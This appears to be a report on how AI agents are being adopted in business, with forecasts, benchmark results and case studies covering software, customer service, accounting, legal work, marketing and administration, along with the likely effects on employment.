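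The last obstacle is the need to redesign the work. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 US companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles around it. But managers can't reorganize work they don't know about. One executive found that employees were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs.

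Companies also have to maintain the tools they build, often for years. The operations director of a large law firm planned to make a recruitment dashboard with AI but dropped the idea after working out the costs of doing so. The companies in the study are all Anthropic's customers, and Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose them for variety, not as a representative sample. The study doesn't include firms that tried Claude and gave up, so the obstacles are probably larger elsewhere.

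### Forecasts of agent adoption

Gartner, a research and advisory company, made the most widely quoted forecasts. In June 2025 it predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. It also expected a third of business software applications to include agents by 2028. Two months later it predicted that 40% would include agents built for particular tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. The definitions differ slightly, but Gartner moved its forecast up by about two years in two months, so the earlier one can't have been very firm.

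Gartner sells advice to the companies that make and buy this software, and dramatic numbers, high or low, attract clients. They also attract clients to the consultancies that install agents and the companies that sell them.

The 2026 data can't yet settle either forecast. The cancellation forecast has another year to run, and it could come true even if agents spread quickly. If firms start 100 projects and cancel 45, they still have 55 more than before. The software forecast is due this month, but it counts products that contain an agent. A payroll supplier can add an agent to its program, and its customers can leave it switched off for years. Gartner's 40% could therefore be right about the software while most offices have noticed little change. This spring, 2.6% of Canadian firms had AI decision systems.

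Firms' own short-range plans have been more reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that US adoption in mid-2025 matched firms' plans from six months earlier. Last winter, firms expected adoption to rise from 18% to 22% within six months, and in early summer it was about 21 to 22%. The Richmond Fed reports that firms in its region exceeded the AI use they had predicted in 2024 for 2026, although AI was still not part of their core operations. These plans cover any use of AI, which is much easier to arrange than a process run by an agent.

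Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to have modest effects over the three years to early 2029, raising productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%. They know their own budgets and staff, but most had probably seen little of what agents could do by late 2026.

Simple extrapolation gives very different dates for firms trying AI and relying on it. The share of US firms using AI has been rising by about eight percentage points a year, and at that pace it would reach half by the end of 2029. The share of Canadian firms with AI decision systems nearly quadrupled in a year, but from a tiny base. It would reach 20% in spring 2029 if it doubled every year, or in spring 2031 if it grew by half each year. One year of growth is too little to choose between those rates, and growth may slow because the first firms to adopt usually face the fewest obstacles.

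## Software development and customer service

Surveys of all firms don't show how much work AI agents already do in software development and customer service. In software, they write most of the code at some companies, although people still do much of the rest of the job. In customer service, they answer simple questions around the clock, but only about one department in five has cut staff because of AI.

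### What developers do besides writing code

Anthropic reported in its October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). It also reported there that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

AI's share is probably much lower elsewhere. In February, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code made about 4% of the saved changes on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. That figure leaves out other AI tools and code people copied from chatbots, so AI's total share was higher.

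The share of code that AI writes is not the same as the share of a developer's job that it does. The table breaks down an invented 40-hour week for a developer at an insurance company.

| Task | Hours | What agents do now |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what users need and choosing what to build | 8 | Draft plans and trial versions for people to choose from |
| Writing and testing new code | 14 | Write most of it at companies that rely on agents |
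| Reviewing colleagues' code | 6 | Find many mistakes, but a person usually gives the approval |
| Updating old code and fixing failures | 12 | Carry out large, repetitive updates and help to trace failures |

If agents take over writing and testing code, the developer gains 14 hours. But if the agents produce three times as much code and people still read all of it, review grows from 6 hours to 18, which uses 12 of the 14 hours. Someone also has to maintain the extra code for years.

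A large gain on one task can therefore become a modest gain overall. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, used Claude Code to move software or data to a new system in 13 days instead of the planned 231, according to Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026). That was about 18 times as fast as planned, but Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, put the rise in productivity at 30%. In late 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers reported an average productivity gain of 50%, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

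Review takes time because code can pass every test and still be unacceptable. Research listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the people in charge of software projects would reject many AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a standard set of real bugs. For example, an agent might fix a bug by copying 50 lines from elsewhere in the program, and developers would then have to keep both copies up to date.

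Salesforce's hiring suggests that it needs fewer programmers than it once expected. Benioff said in June that the company would not hire more software engineers next year. In August it announced 133 layoffs, many of them in engineering. But it has also hired senior engineers from Microsoft, and the layoff notices don't mention AI (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*). Salesforce sells AI agents, so Benioff has a reason to credit AI for such decisions.

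### METR's trials with experienced developers

Developers' own estimates of how much AI helps them can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

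These developers knew their code very well, so AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. The tools they used are also at least a year and a half old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
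| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger because the trial left out many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

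Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9 with it, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 83, a saving of about 25%. If the developer leaves the last task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much speed had increased since early 2025.

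METR's pilot study of November 2026 avoided the selection of tasks by giving everyone the same one, but nobody in it worked without AI.

### When agents could do most software work

In April the AI Futures Project's medians for an Automated Coder were mid-2028 and mid-2030, and its November forecast implies an earlier date.

That milestone concerns the leading AI company, where engineers already direct agents all day. A regional insurer may depend on a program from the 1990s that has few automated tests and whose original programmers have retired. Agents could do most of the software work at companies like this by the end of 2029 only if an Automated Coder existed by about 2028 and handled old code well. The companies would also have to stop having a person read every change. For instance, they could let agents release small changes that pass the tests and keep human review for changes that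 affect payments or personal data.

Software companies could plausibly manage this by 2029. The economy as a whole is unlikely to, because even on that schedule most firms would have only a year or two to change how they approve and release software.

The end of 2033 is a much easier deadline. Even if an Automated Coder didn't arrive until mid-2030, firms would have three and a half years to use it. The insurer could have agents write the missing tests and rebuild the old program, then run both versions for a year to check that they charge every customer the same premium. People could still choose what to build, which takes only 8 of the 40 hours in the example. The main risk to this forecast is that agents keep failing on large, complicated systems, as OpenAI's agents often did in the company's own research this year.

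### How AI helps support staff

A customer service department answers questions, changes orders and bookings, and works out why a product has stopped working. It also handles complaints that its rules don't cover and tells the rest of the company about recurring faults. AI agents now answer many of the simple questions and make a growing share of the routine changes. In a survey of 3,566 customers in February and March, Gartner (2026) found that 58% of those who use generative AI had used it to complete a task, not just to get an answer.

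The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), is about AI that helps staff instead of replacing them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support workers at a company that sells business software. The company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies they could edit or ignore during text chats. Workers got it at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

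Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced improved by about a third, while the best worked only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant was trained on past chats, including those of the best workers, so it passed their methods on to newcomers.

A 15% gain would let a department resolve the same number of issues in 13% fewer working hours. But the company introduced the assistant before ChatGPT existed, and current agents can look up an account and issue a refund themselves. The study is good evidence that AI helps with this work, but it doesn't show how much of the work agents could now do alone.

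### Klarna's return to hiring people

The best-known claim about replacing support staff came from Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments. In February 2024 it announced that its new AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time human support workers. Fortune (2024) reported that conversations now lasted two minutes instead of eleven and that repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%. If the assistant answered the easiest questions, comparing these times overstates how much faster it is than human workers. According to the trade publication CX Dive, customers often contacted Klarna just to ask whether they had paid.

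In May 2025 Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has since said the company focused too much on cost, and he describes human help as a "VIP experience". Klarna now recruits some of its customers to answer inquiries when they have time, much as Uber recruits drivers.

Klarna kept using the assistant, though. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). The agent equivalent had risen only 22% in 21 months, while AI models improved greatly. Klarna seems to have automated the easy questions almost immediately and made slow progress with the rest, although the company calculates the agent equivalents itself.

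Klarna's total headcount is a poor guide to what happened in customer service, because most of the people the assistant replaced worked for outside contractors. Siemiatkowski says the contractors moved them to other clients and nobody lost a job. Klarna's own workforce had already shrunk to 5,545 by the end of 2023, before it announced the assistant, according to Stock Analysis' *Klarna Group plc (KLAR)*. The workforce was down to 2,907 in September 2025.

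Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, without layoffs. Fortune (2026) reports that about 20% of Klarna's staff leave each year. If the company replaced none of them, it would fall below 2,000 in about two years. Klarna could therefore replace roughly half of the people who leave and still meet his forecast.

### Salesforce's smaller support team

Salesforce employs many support staff and sells the AI agents that might replace them. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because agents now handled many of the inquiries. The company said it had moved hundreds of these people to other work, such as sales, so not all of the roughly 4,000 were laid off.

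Salesforce's 2026 layoffs are harder to connect with AI in customer service. Sunil (2026) reported in *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts* that the June round affected the team behind Agentforce, the company's own agent product. The August round fell mainly on engineers and was tiny for a company with about 80,000 employees. The figure of 5,000 support staff is more than a year old, and the current number can't be worked out from either round.

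Salesforce is still spending heavily on service agents. In June, Salesforce (2026) agreed to buy Fin, whose agent answers customers by chat, email and phone, for about $3.6 billion. By May, Agentforce's annualized revenue was already more than $1 billion. Companies are willing to pay for these products, but sales alone don't show whether buyers have recovered what they spent.

### How Gartner's forecasts stand

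In March 2025, Gartner predicted that AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human help by 2029, cutting operating costs by 30%. In June, it predicted that half of the organizations planning to shrink their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans by 2027. Both forecasts could come true if, for example, departments automate most simple questions and use the time saved to serve more customers.

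The forecast about abandoned plans looks plausible so far. In an October 2025 survey of 321 service leaders, 20% said they had reduced staff because of AI, and 31% said they had either made layoffs because of AI or planned to by the end of March 2027 (Gartner, 2026). In the newest survey, which covered 275 leaders, the share that had reduced staff was 21%, according to *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026). Some of the planned layoffs may still be coming, or companies may have dropped them. Gartner would have to survey the same companies twice to find out.

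Companies also reduce staff without layoffs. In the 2025 survey, 63% of leaders were letting frontline staff numbers fall by not replacing people who left. That is three times the share who said AI had reduced their staff, so some of these leaders must have had reasons other than AI or had only just begun. In the newest survey, companies that had cut staff because of AI had cut 16.7% on average. If all the companies in the survey were the same size, the cuts would total about 3.5% of their combined service staff.

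Gartner's predicted 30% saving looks further away. Gartner (2026) surveyed service departments in April and May and found that their AI spending had risen by 38% while their total budgets grew by 2%. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI ROI falls short for customer service* that only 4% of departments had achieved the return they expected from AI. Some may have expected too much, and the costs of setting up an agent come before the savings. The 80% forecast is harder to judge because Gartner didn't define a "common" issue when it announced it.

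Some of Gartner's other forecasts are too easy to satisfy. Gartner (2025) predicted that no Fortune 500 company would fully eliminate human customer service by 2028, which would hold even if a bank cut its support staff from 10,000 to 50. The prediction that half of the companies that blamed AI for staff cuts will rehire by 2027 is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong. In October, Gartner (2026) also predicted that companies would rehire 30% of the employees they had replaced with AI, in any function, by 2029. The earlier forecast counts companies and this one counts employees, so the 30% figure isn't a downward revision.

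### When agents could do most customer service

Resolving most common issues would not automate most of the work. Suppose a department receives 1,000 inquiries a week.

| | Common issues | Unusual issues |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries a week | 700 | 300 |
| Staff time for each | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total staff time | 3,500 minutes | 6,000 minutes |

An agent that resolves 80% of the common issues handles 560 of the 1,000 inquiries but saves only 2,800 of the 9,500 minutes of staff time, or 29%. To save more than half of that time, it would have to resolve every common issue and just over a fifth of the unusual ones.

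For that to happen in most departments by the end of 2029, agents would have to become reliable at problems that take a person 20 minutes and often involve several systems. Companies would also have to let agents grant refunds and make exceptions. AI had cut total service staff by only a few percent by the summer of 2026, so change would have to come much faster. Agents could well meet Gartner's 80% target by 2029 while people still did most of the work.

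Automating most of customer service by 2033 is realistic if agents can handle many unusual issues by about 2029. Companies wouldn't need layoffs. If 20% of staff left each year, as at Klarna, and a department replaced none of them, it would shrink by 59% in four years. Contracts with outside call centers would also come up for renewal during that time.

Customers could slow the shift to AI agents in customer service, but probably less than surveys suggest. In the 2026 customer survey, 87% said companies that use generative AI must offer a way to reach a person, although 50% said AI made service easier. A company can offer that choice with a small team if few customers use it. If the agent keeps failing and customers have to argue with it before they reach a person, far more of them will ask for one immediately next time.

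The number of inquiries may change too. About three times as many customers had used an outside tool such as ChatGPT for their latest problem as had used the company's own chatbot, so some easy questions may never reach the company. But customers whose AI assistants can follow up on late refunds might pursue all of them, including $4 refunds they would once have ignored.

### Why mistakes are easier to fix in software

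Developers can test a change before any customer sees it. They also keep a record of every earlier version of the code, so they can often restore one within minutes. These tests and records existed long before AI, which is one reason agents could become useful to developers so quickly.

A service agent talks to the customer directly, and the company may have to honor what the agent says, as Air Canada did. Feedback is also less clear. A customer who never writes again may be satisfied or may have given up. Klarna's fall in repeat inquiries is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the assistant solved more problems.

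Customer service suits AI agents because it is repetitive. If 1,000 people ask where their parcels are, an agent with a single connection to the courier's tracking system can answer nearly all of them. The company can also test an agent on thousands of old conversations before customers use it. Software development is less repetitive, because developers can copy code that already works.

Agents struggle with unusual cases that resemble no earlier case. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant brought customer service workers the largest gains on moderately rare problems, which each worker seldom saw but which appeared often enough in the data for the assistant to learn from. If a customer's parcel went to a neighbor who has since died, there may be no similar case to learn from. Someone has to decide what would be fair, and the company can't test the answer. An unusual software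 bug may take days to understand, but once a developer can reproduce it, a test can usually confirm that it is fixed.

Restoring an earlier version of the code won't bring back customer records that a faulty program deleted without a backup, or make leaked records private again. Companies will therefore probably keep human reviewers longest for software that handles money or personal data.

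## Accounting, legal work, marketing and administration

Finance, legal and personnel departments handle money and personal data, so they have good reason to be cautious about agents. A mistake in marketing usually does less harm, but good work is harder to define in advance.

One forecast with dates covers all of these functions. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from nearly every US occupation. An answer succeeded if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. The table gives average success rates for 41 models, none newer than the third quarter of 2025.

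| Type of work | Success rate | Average time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Arts, design and media | 57.4% | 14.1 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

If the trend among the best models continues, they will succeed on 88% to 97% of such tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound, because computing power may not keep growing as fast as it has. But their data end before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so progress could also be faster than they assumed.

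The forecast covers only part of an employee's job, because each prompt contained all the information the model needed and answers were limited to 700 words. By 2030, AI should therefore be able to write an acceptable reply to a supplier when someone gives it the facts, but an agent in a real finance department has to find those facts before it can reply.

### Accounting and finance

Agents can now find the right records for a month-end close, post entries and compare accounts, but they rarely get every part of a difficult task right. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 160 tasks in ten invented companies, each with accounting software and dozens of files. Accountants wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. In July the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria.

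Consistency was much worse. Each model attempted every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right every time. The testers had chosen work that earlier models did badly, so agents probably do better on everyday bookkeeping. Mercor, the company that runs the test, reports in *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* that the test now has only 100 tasks and the top score is 71.5%. Because the tasks changed, it is impossible to say how much of that rise comes from better agents. Mercor still concludes that agents "cannot yet reliably close the books".

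When the best models fail, the cause is usually poor judgment. None of the 74 failures that Benchek and colleagues classified came from using software incorrectly. Typically, the model found the right documents but applied the wrong rule to them. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, shows the same weakness. Misreading or poor professional judgment caused 85% of the faulty spreadsheets by Claude and GPT agents, and errors in building or delivering the files caused 13%. Connecting an agent to better accounting software would therefore fix few of these mistakes.

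AI already saves accountants time when they supervise it. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) examined records from 79 small and mid-sized firms and found that those using AI-based accounting software closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Their accountants also moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as talking to clients. These firms had chosen to use AI, so they may have been better organized to begin with. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept answers it had flagged as uncertain.

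The main obstacle is that an AI agent can prepare financial statements and audit opinions but can't be sued over them. A professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Financial Specialists* points out that auditors are liable for their opinions and companies for their financial statements.

### From a supplier's invoice to its payment

These limits apply when, for example, a company is invoiced for 40 office chairs but receives only 38. Software handled parts of invoice processing long before agents existed.

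| Step | Who or what can do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Automated before agents for standard layouts; agents can now read many others | Older software often needs a template for each layout |
| Matching to an order | Automated before agents when the records agree | Fixed rules can compare quantities and prices |
| Resolving mismatches | Now possible with agents for common causes | Someone has to search records and write to people |
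| Approval | Reserved for a person, except for small or routine amounts | Someone has to answer for the spending |
| Payment | Automated before agents; a person confirms new bank details | Sending an approved payment needs no judgment, but reversing it is hard |
| Audit | Searches for errors automated before agents; agents can examine more records; a person signs the auditor's opinion | The auditor is liable for the opinion |

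Reading real documents is harder than most tests suggest. *FinBalance* (2026), a test that uses artificial documents, lists difficulties that real ones add, including handwriting, missing pages and scanning errors.

To match an invoice, software compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record. If all three show 40 chairs at the same price, no one needs to check the invoice. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), in which developers describe their own system for this work, lists the usual complications: suppliers whose names vary between records, payments split across months, and invoices dated in a different period from the payment. Older programs stop at such cases, but an agent can work out that "Hartley Seating" and "Hartley Group Ltd" are the same supplier.

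The two missing chairs may be on a later truck, or the warehouse may have miscounted. An agent can ask both the warehouse and the supplier, but it may accept the wrong person's word. In one accounting test, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. Similarly, an agent might treat a warehouse manager's "fine by me" as approval from the person who controls the furniture budget.

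Companies usually have one person enter an invoice and another approve it, so that a thief would need an accomplice. If a single AI agent resolves a mismatch in an invoice, approves it and pays it, one error or malicious email can get through all three steps. Fraudsters often send false bank details that look like a routine update from a supplier, so a person should confirm any change by calling a number already on file.

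### How much invoice work agents could take over by 2029 and 2033

Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month and its existing software matches 700 of them. Staff spend 20 minutes on each of the 300 mismatches, two minutes approving each of the 1,000 invoices, and another 1,000 minutes on payment checks and audits, for a total of 150 hours a month.

On the slow path, staff spend ten minutes checking every mismatch that an agent resolves. On the fast path, they check one in ten, so checking takes an average of one minute per resolved mismatch. Payment checks and audits take the same time throughout. All the figures are assumptions.

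| | Slow, 2029 | Fast, 2029 | Slow, 2033 | Fast, 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatches the agent resolves | 50% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Average checking time for each | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Invoices approved automatically | 0% | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| Staff time a month | 125 hours | 51 hours | 100 hours | 30 hours |
| Saving | 17% | 66% | 33% | 80% |

The difference comes mainly from how much the company trusts the agent. Giving the slow company in 2029 only the better agent cuts its staff time from 125 hours to 110. Giving it only the lighter checks and automatic approval cuts the time to 79 hours. The gap is wider in 2033, when the better agent alone saves about 8 hours and the lighter checks and automatic approval alone save 56.

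But a company should relax its rules only if the agent makes few mistakes. In 2029, the agent resolves 240 mismatches a month on the fast path. If it got 2% of those wrong, checking one in ten would miss about four errors a month.

The fast path for 2029 requires very capable agents by about 2028 and an auditor who accepts the new controls within a year. Few firms let AI make decisions today, so most will probably be closer to the slow path in 2029. By 2033 they will have had time to test an agent on several years of invoices, which makes the fast path much more plausible.

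### Legal work

Agents can research a legal question and draft an answer, but a lawyer still has to check it for omissions. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions written by practicing US attorneys. An answer counted as fully right only if it met every requirement and its sources were real. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of the questions fully right, although it earned 85.4% of the available points. All the models did worse when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities.

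The AI company Harvey has an even stricter test of complete legal matters. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports that a matter typically has 57 criteria, and missing one fails the whole matter. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a best score of 27.4%. An agent that met each criterion 98% of the time would pass only about 32% of such matters if its misses were independent, so an agent could score this low even if its work were nearly complete.

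Other legal scores have risen fast. On *APEX-Agents* (2026), which includes corporate law, the best agent scored 24.0% in January, and Mercor now lists a top score of 84.2%. The scoring may have changed between the two results. The tasks are also public, so developers could have trained their models on them.

Lawyers don't always meet these standards themselves. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues examined 188 debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court had ruled against someone who hadn't responded, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). Court attorneys have about four minutes for each case.

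The researchers built an assistant that checks the legal requirements and highlights the evidence in the case files, while judges and court staff would still make the decision. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. The students had more time than court staff do, so the gains in a busy court could differ.

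Confidentiality is a large obstacle for law firms. Some clients restrict the use of AI on their cases, and firms may need a client's consent before using it with confidential information (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026, *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*). A firm could therefore have an excellent agent but be unable to use it on its most valuable work. Lawyers also sign their court filings and are responsible for the contents.

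Lawyers' lack of confidence with AI is another limit. In a survey of 200 legal professionals, more than 80% of teams had broad access to AI, but fewer than a third were very confident using it (Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here’s What We Learned* (2026)). The article is by people who sell AI training to lawyers.

The MIT forecast is weakest for legal work because it includes only 600 ratings of legal answers, compared with more than 5,000 for office support. A professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Lawyers and Law Clerks* sees a strong chance that lawyers will use their political influence to protect their profession from AI.

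### Marketing and design

Marketing staff use AI to write advertisements, produce variations and make rough images. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make ads with either another person or an AI agent. The participants made 11,024 ads. Teams with AI produced 50% more ads per worker, and independent judges rated their text more highly. The researchers also ran ads on the social network X, where people saw them about five million times.

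An ad is easier to judge than most creative work because the advertiser can count clicks and sales. A shoe shop can run 20 versions of an ad for a day and keep the one that sells the most shoes. It can't test a new logo that way, since the logo has to suit products the shop hasn't designed yet.

Taste is therefore the main obstacle. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists largely of design work, even the best agent satisfies fewer than half of clients. The MIT forecast for 2030 covers only written work, so it is a better guide to product descriptions than to packaging.

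### Personnel, purchasing and administration

Administrative work had the highest success rate of the four groups in the MIT study, and its tasks were the shortest. Typical examples are preparing a letter for a new employee, comparing three quotes for printer paper and summarizing a meeting.

Companies can already choose from many specialized agents for this work. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) catalogues 200 business agents, including 69 for finance, 47 for personnel and 24 for purchasing. Its descriptions of each agent's purpose are evidence of what developers are building, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the agents work.

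Exceptions are the main obstacle for agents. An agent can book leave for 500 employees by applying the company's rules, but those rules are not enough when an employee moves abroad during sick leave. How to handle that case may depend on two countries' laws and on what a manager promised in a phone call. In purchasing, an agent can find the cheapest supplier of packaging but may lack any record that a more expensive one delivered during a strike.

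The law also requires human involvement in some decisions about people. EU data protection law generally gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them, such as the rejection of a job application. An agent could still sort the applications and arrange interviews.

### Which work companies automate first

Companies tend to automate repetitive work with checkable results first. Economists have long called tasks routine when people can write down rules for them, a definition that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) traces to a 2003 study. Ordinary software already did much of that work, such as matching an invoice to an order. Agents extend automation to cases where the rules are incomplete but someone can check the answer, such as finding two chairs missing from an order. People continue to handle approvals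 and unusual cases the longest.

AI's ability explains only part of this order. In the MIT study, AI succeeded at 49.8% of legal tasks and 63.9% of office tasks, a fairly small gap, and newer models improved by similar amounts in most types of work. If that continues, by 2030 the order will depend more on who is responsible for mistakes than on what AI can do.

Illustration doesn't fit the pattern. No formula can measure how good a drawing is, yet demand for freelance illustrators changed soon after image generators appeared. A buyer can see at a glance whether a picture will do, and a mediocre picture on a company blog does little harm.

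People who represent themselves in court are a harder case, because they often can't tell whether a legal argument is sound and may lose a great deal if it isn't. In US federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, the share involving someone without a lawyer stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. It reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025.

Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. By 2025 the share had risen 6.6 percentage points more in the non-prisoner cases, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. The rise was especially large in several types of case that require a lot of writing, though this doesn't prove that AI caused it. The researchers work for a company that makes legal AI tests, but their court figures don't depend on those tests.

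If AI did cause much of the rise, it is because these people can use it without anyone's permission. Their alternatives are to pay a lawyer or drop the case, so even an unreliable draft may look worthwhile. A company's lawyer has to satisfy a client, an employer and often an insurer before using the same tool.

How easy a task is to check therefore only partly predicts whether a business will automate it by 2029. Employees can use AI for internal slides and first drafts as soon as they find it useful, even if nobody can measure the quality. Supplier payments are much easier to check, but they may take years longer to automate because a clerk who wants to hand them over to AI can't make that decision alone.

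## Does automating tasks reduce jobs?

A company that lets an agent pay its suppliers needs less clerk time per invoice, but it may still employ as many clerks. In the US, the clearest change so far is that companies are hiring fewer young people into occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

### How automation can lower or raise employment

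The most direct effect of automation is substitution, in which an agent does work that an employer used to pay a person to do. Three other effects also influence the number of jobs.

Automation can lower prices, which leads customers to buy more. Suppose a town has 100 bookkeepers who serve small shops for $400 a month per shop. Agents then halve the labor that each shop's books require, and the price falls to $200. The effect on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. When the price halves, sales grow by a factor of 2 to the power *e*. Each sale needs half as much labor, so:

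employment afterward = employment before × 2^*e* / 2 = employment before × 2^(*e* − 1)

| Elasticity (*e*) | Growth in sales | Employment factor | Bookkeepers afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41x | 0.71 | 71 |
| 1 | 2x | 1 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.83x | 1.41 | 141 |

The example assumes that labor is the only cost, agents are free and competition forces the bookkeepers to pass on the whole saving. If wages were 60% of the cost, halving the labor would cut the price by 30%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, the town would then need only 85 bookkeepers. The elasticity would have to be about 1.9 to keep all 100 employed.

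The example also assumes that the elasticity stays the same however far the price falls, which can't be true forever. If the price fell by 90%, shops with an elasticity of 1.5 would buy 32 times as much bookkeeping. The number of people doing a job can therefore grow while automation is partial, then shrink once customers have all they want of the service. Shops might also use an agent themselves and stop paying a bookkeeper.

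Automation can also create new tasks, such as checking agents' work or connecting agents to a company's software. The people who lose work may not be the ones who get these tasks.

Finally, employers can cut hiring long before they lay anyone off. Suppose an accounts department of 100 loses 12 people a year and normally replaces them with 12 graduates. If it hires only six a year, after three years it will have 82 people, or 18% fewer, but it will have hired half as many graduates (18 instead of 36).

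### What exposure measures

Most studies of AI and jobs start with exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. One common measure, by Eloundou and colleagues, uses GPT-4's ratings of the tasks in a US government catalogue of occupations, so it can include work that nobody has yet given to AI. The Anthropic Economic Index instead counts what people ask Claude to do, which leaves out work they give to other companies' models.

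Jobs with high exposure won't necessarily disappear. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives several reasons people might keep jobs whose tasks AI can do: customers may want to deal with a person, someone may have to be accountable, or lower costs may raise demand. OpenAI benefits if people find its products less threatening, but the elasticity example shows that the point about demand is sound.

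### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI may be reducing jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated in August 2026. They use records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare how employment has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

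Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample rose by about 6%.

The gap comes from hiring. Young people in exposed occupations haven't been leaving or losing their jobs at a higher rate than before. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them work. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, and it is harder to explain by a general slowdown.

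The economists compared the most exposed group with the least exposed one and adjusted for several other differences between occupations, but such differences could still account for part of the gap. The intervals below are approximate and are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Difference allowed for | Shortfall in the most exposed group, ages 22 to 25 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
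| None | 18 percentage points | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15 points | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 points | −3 to 19 |

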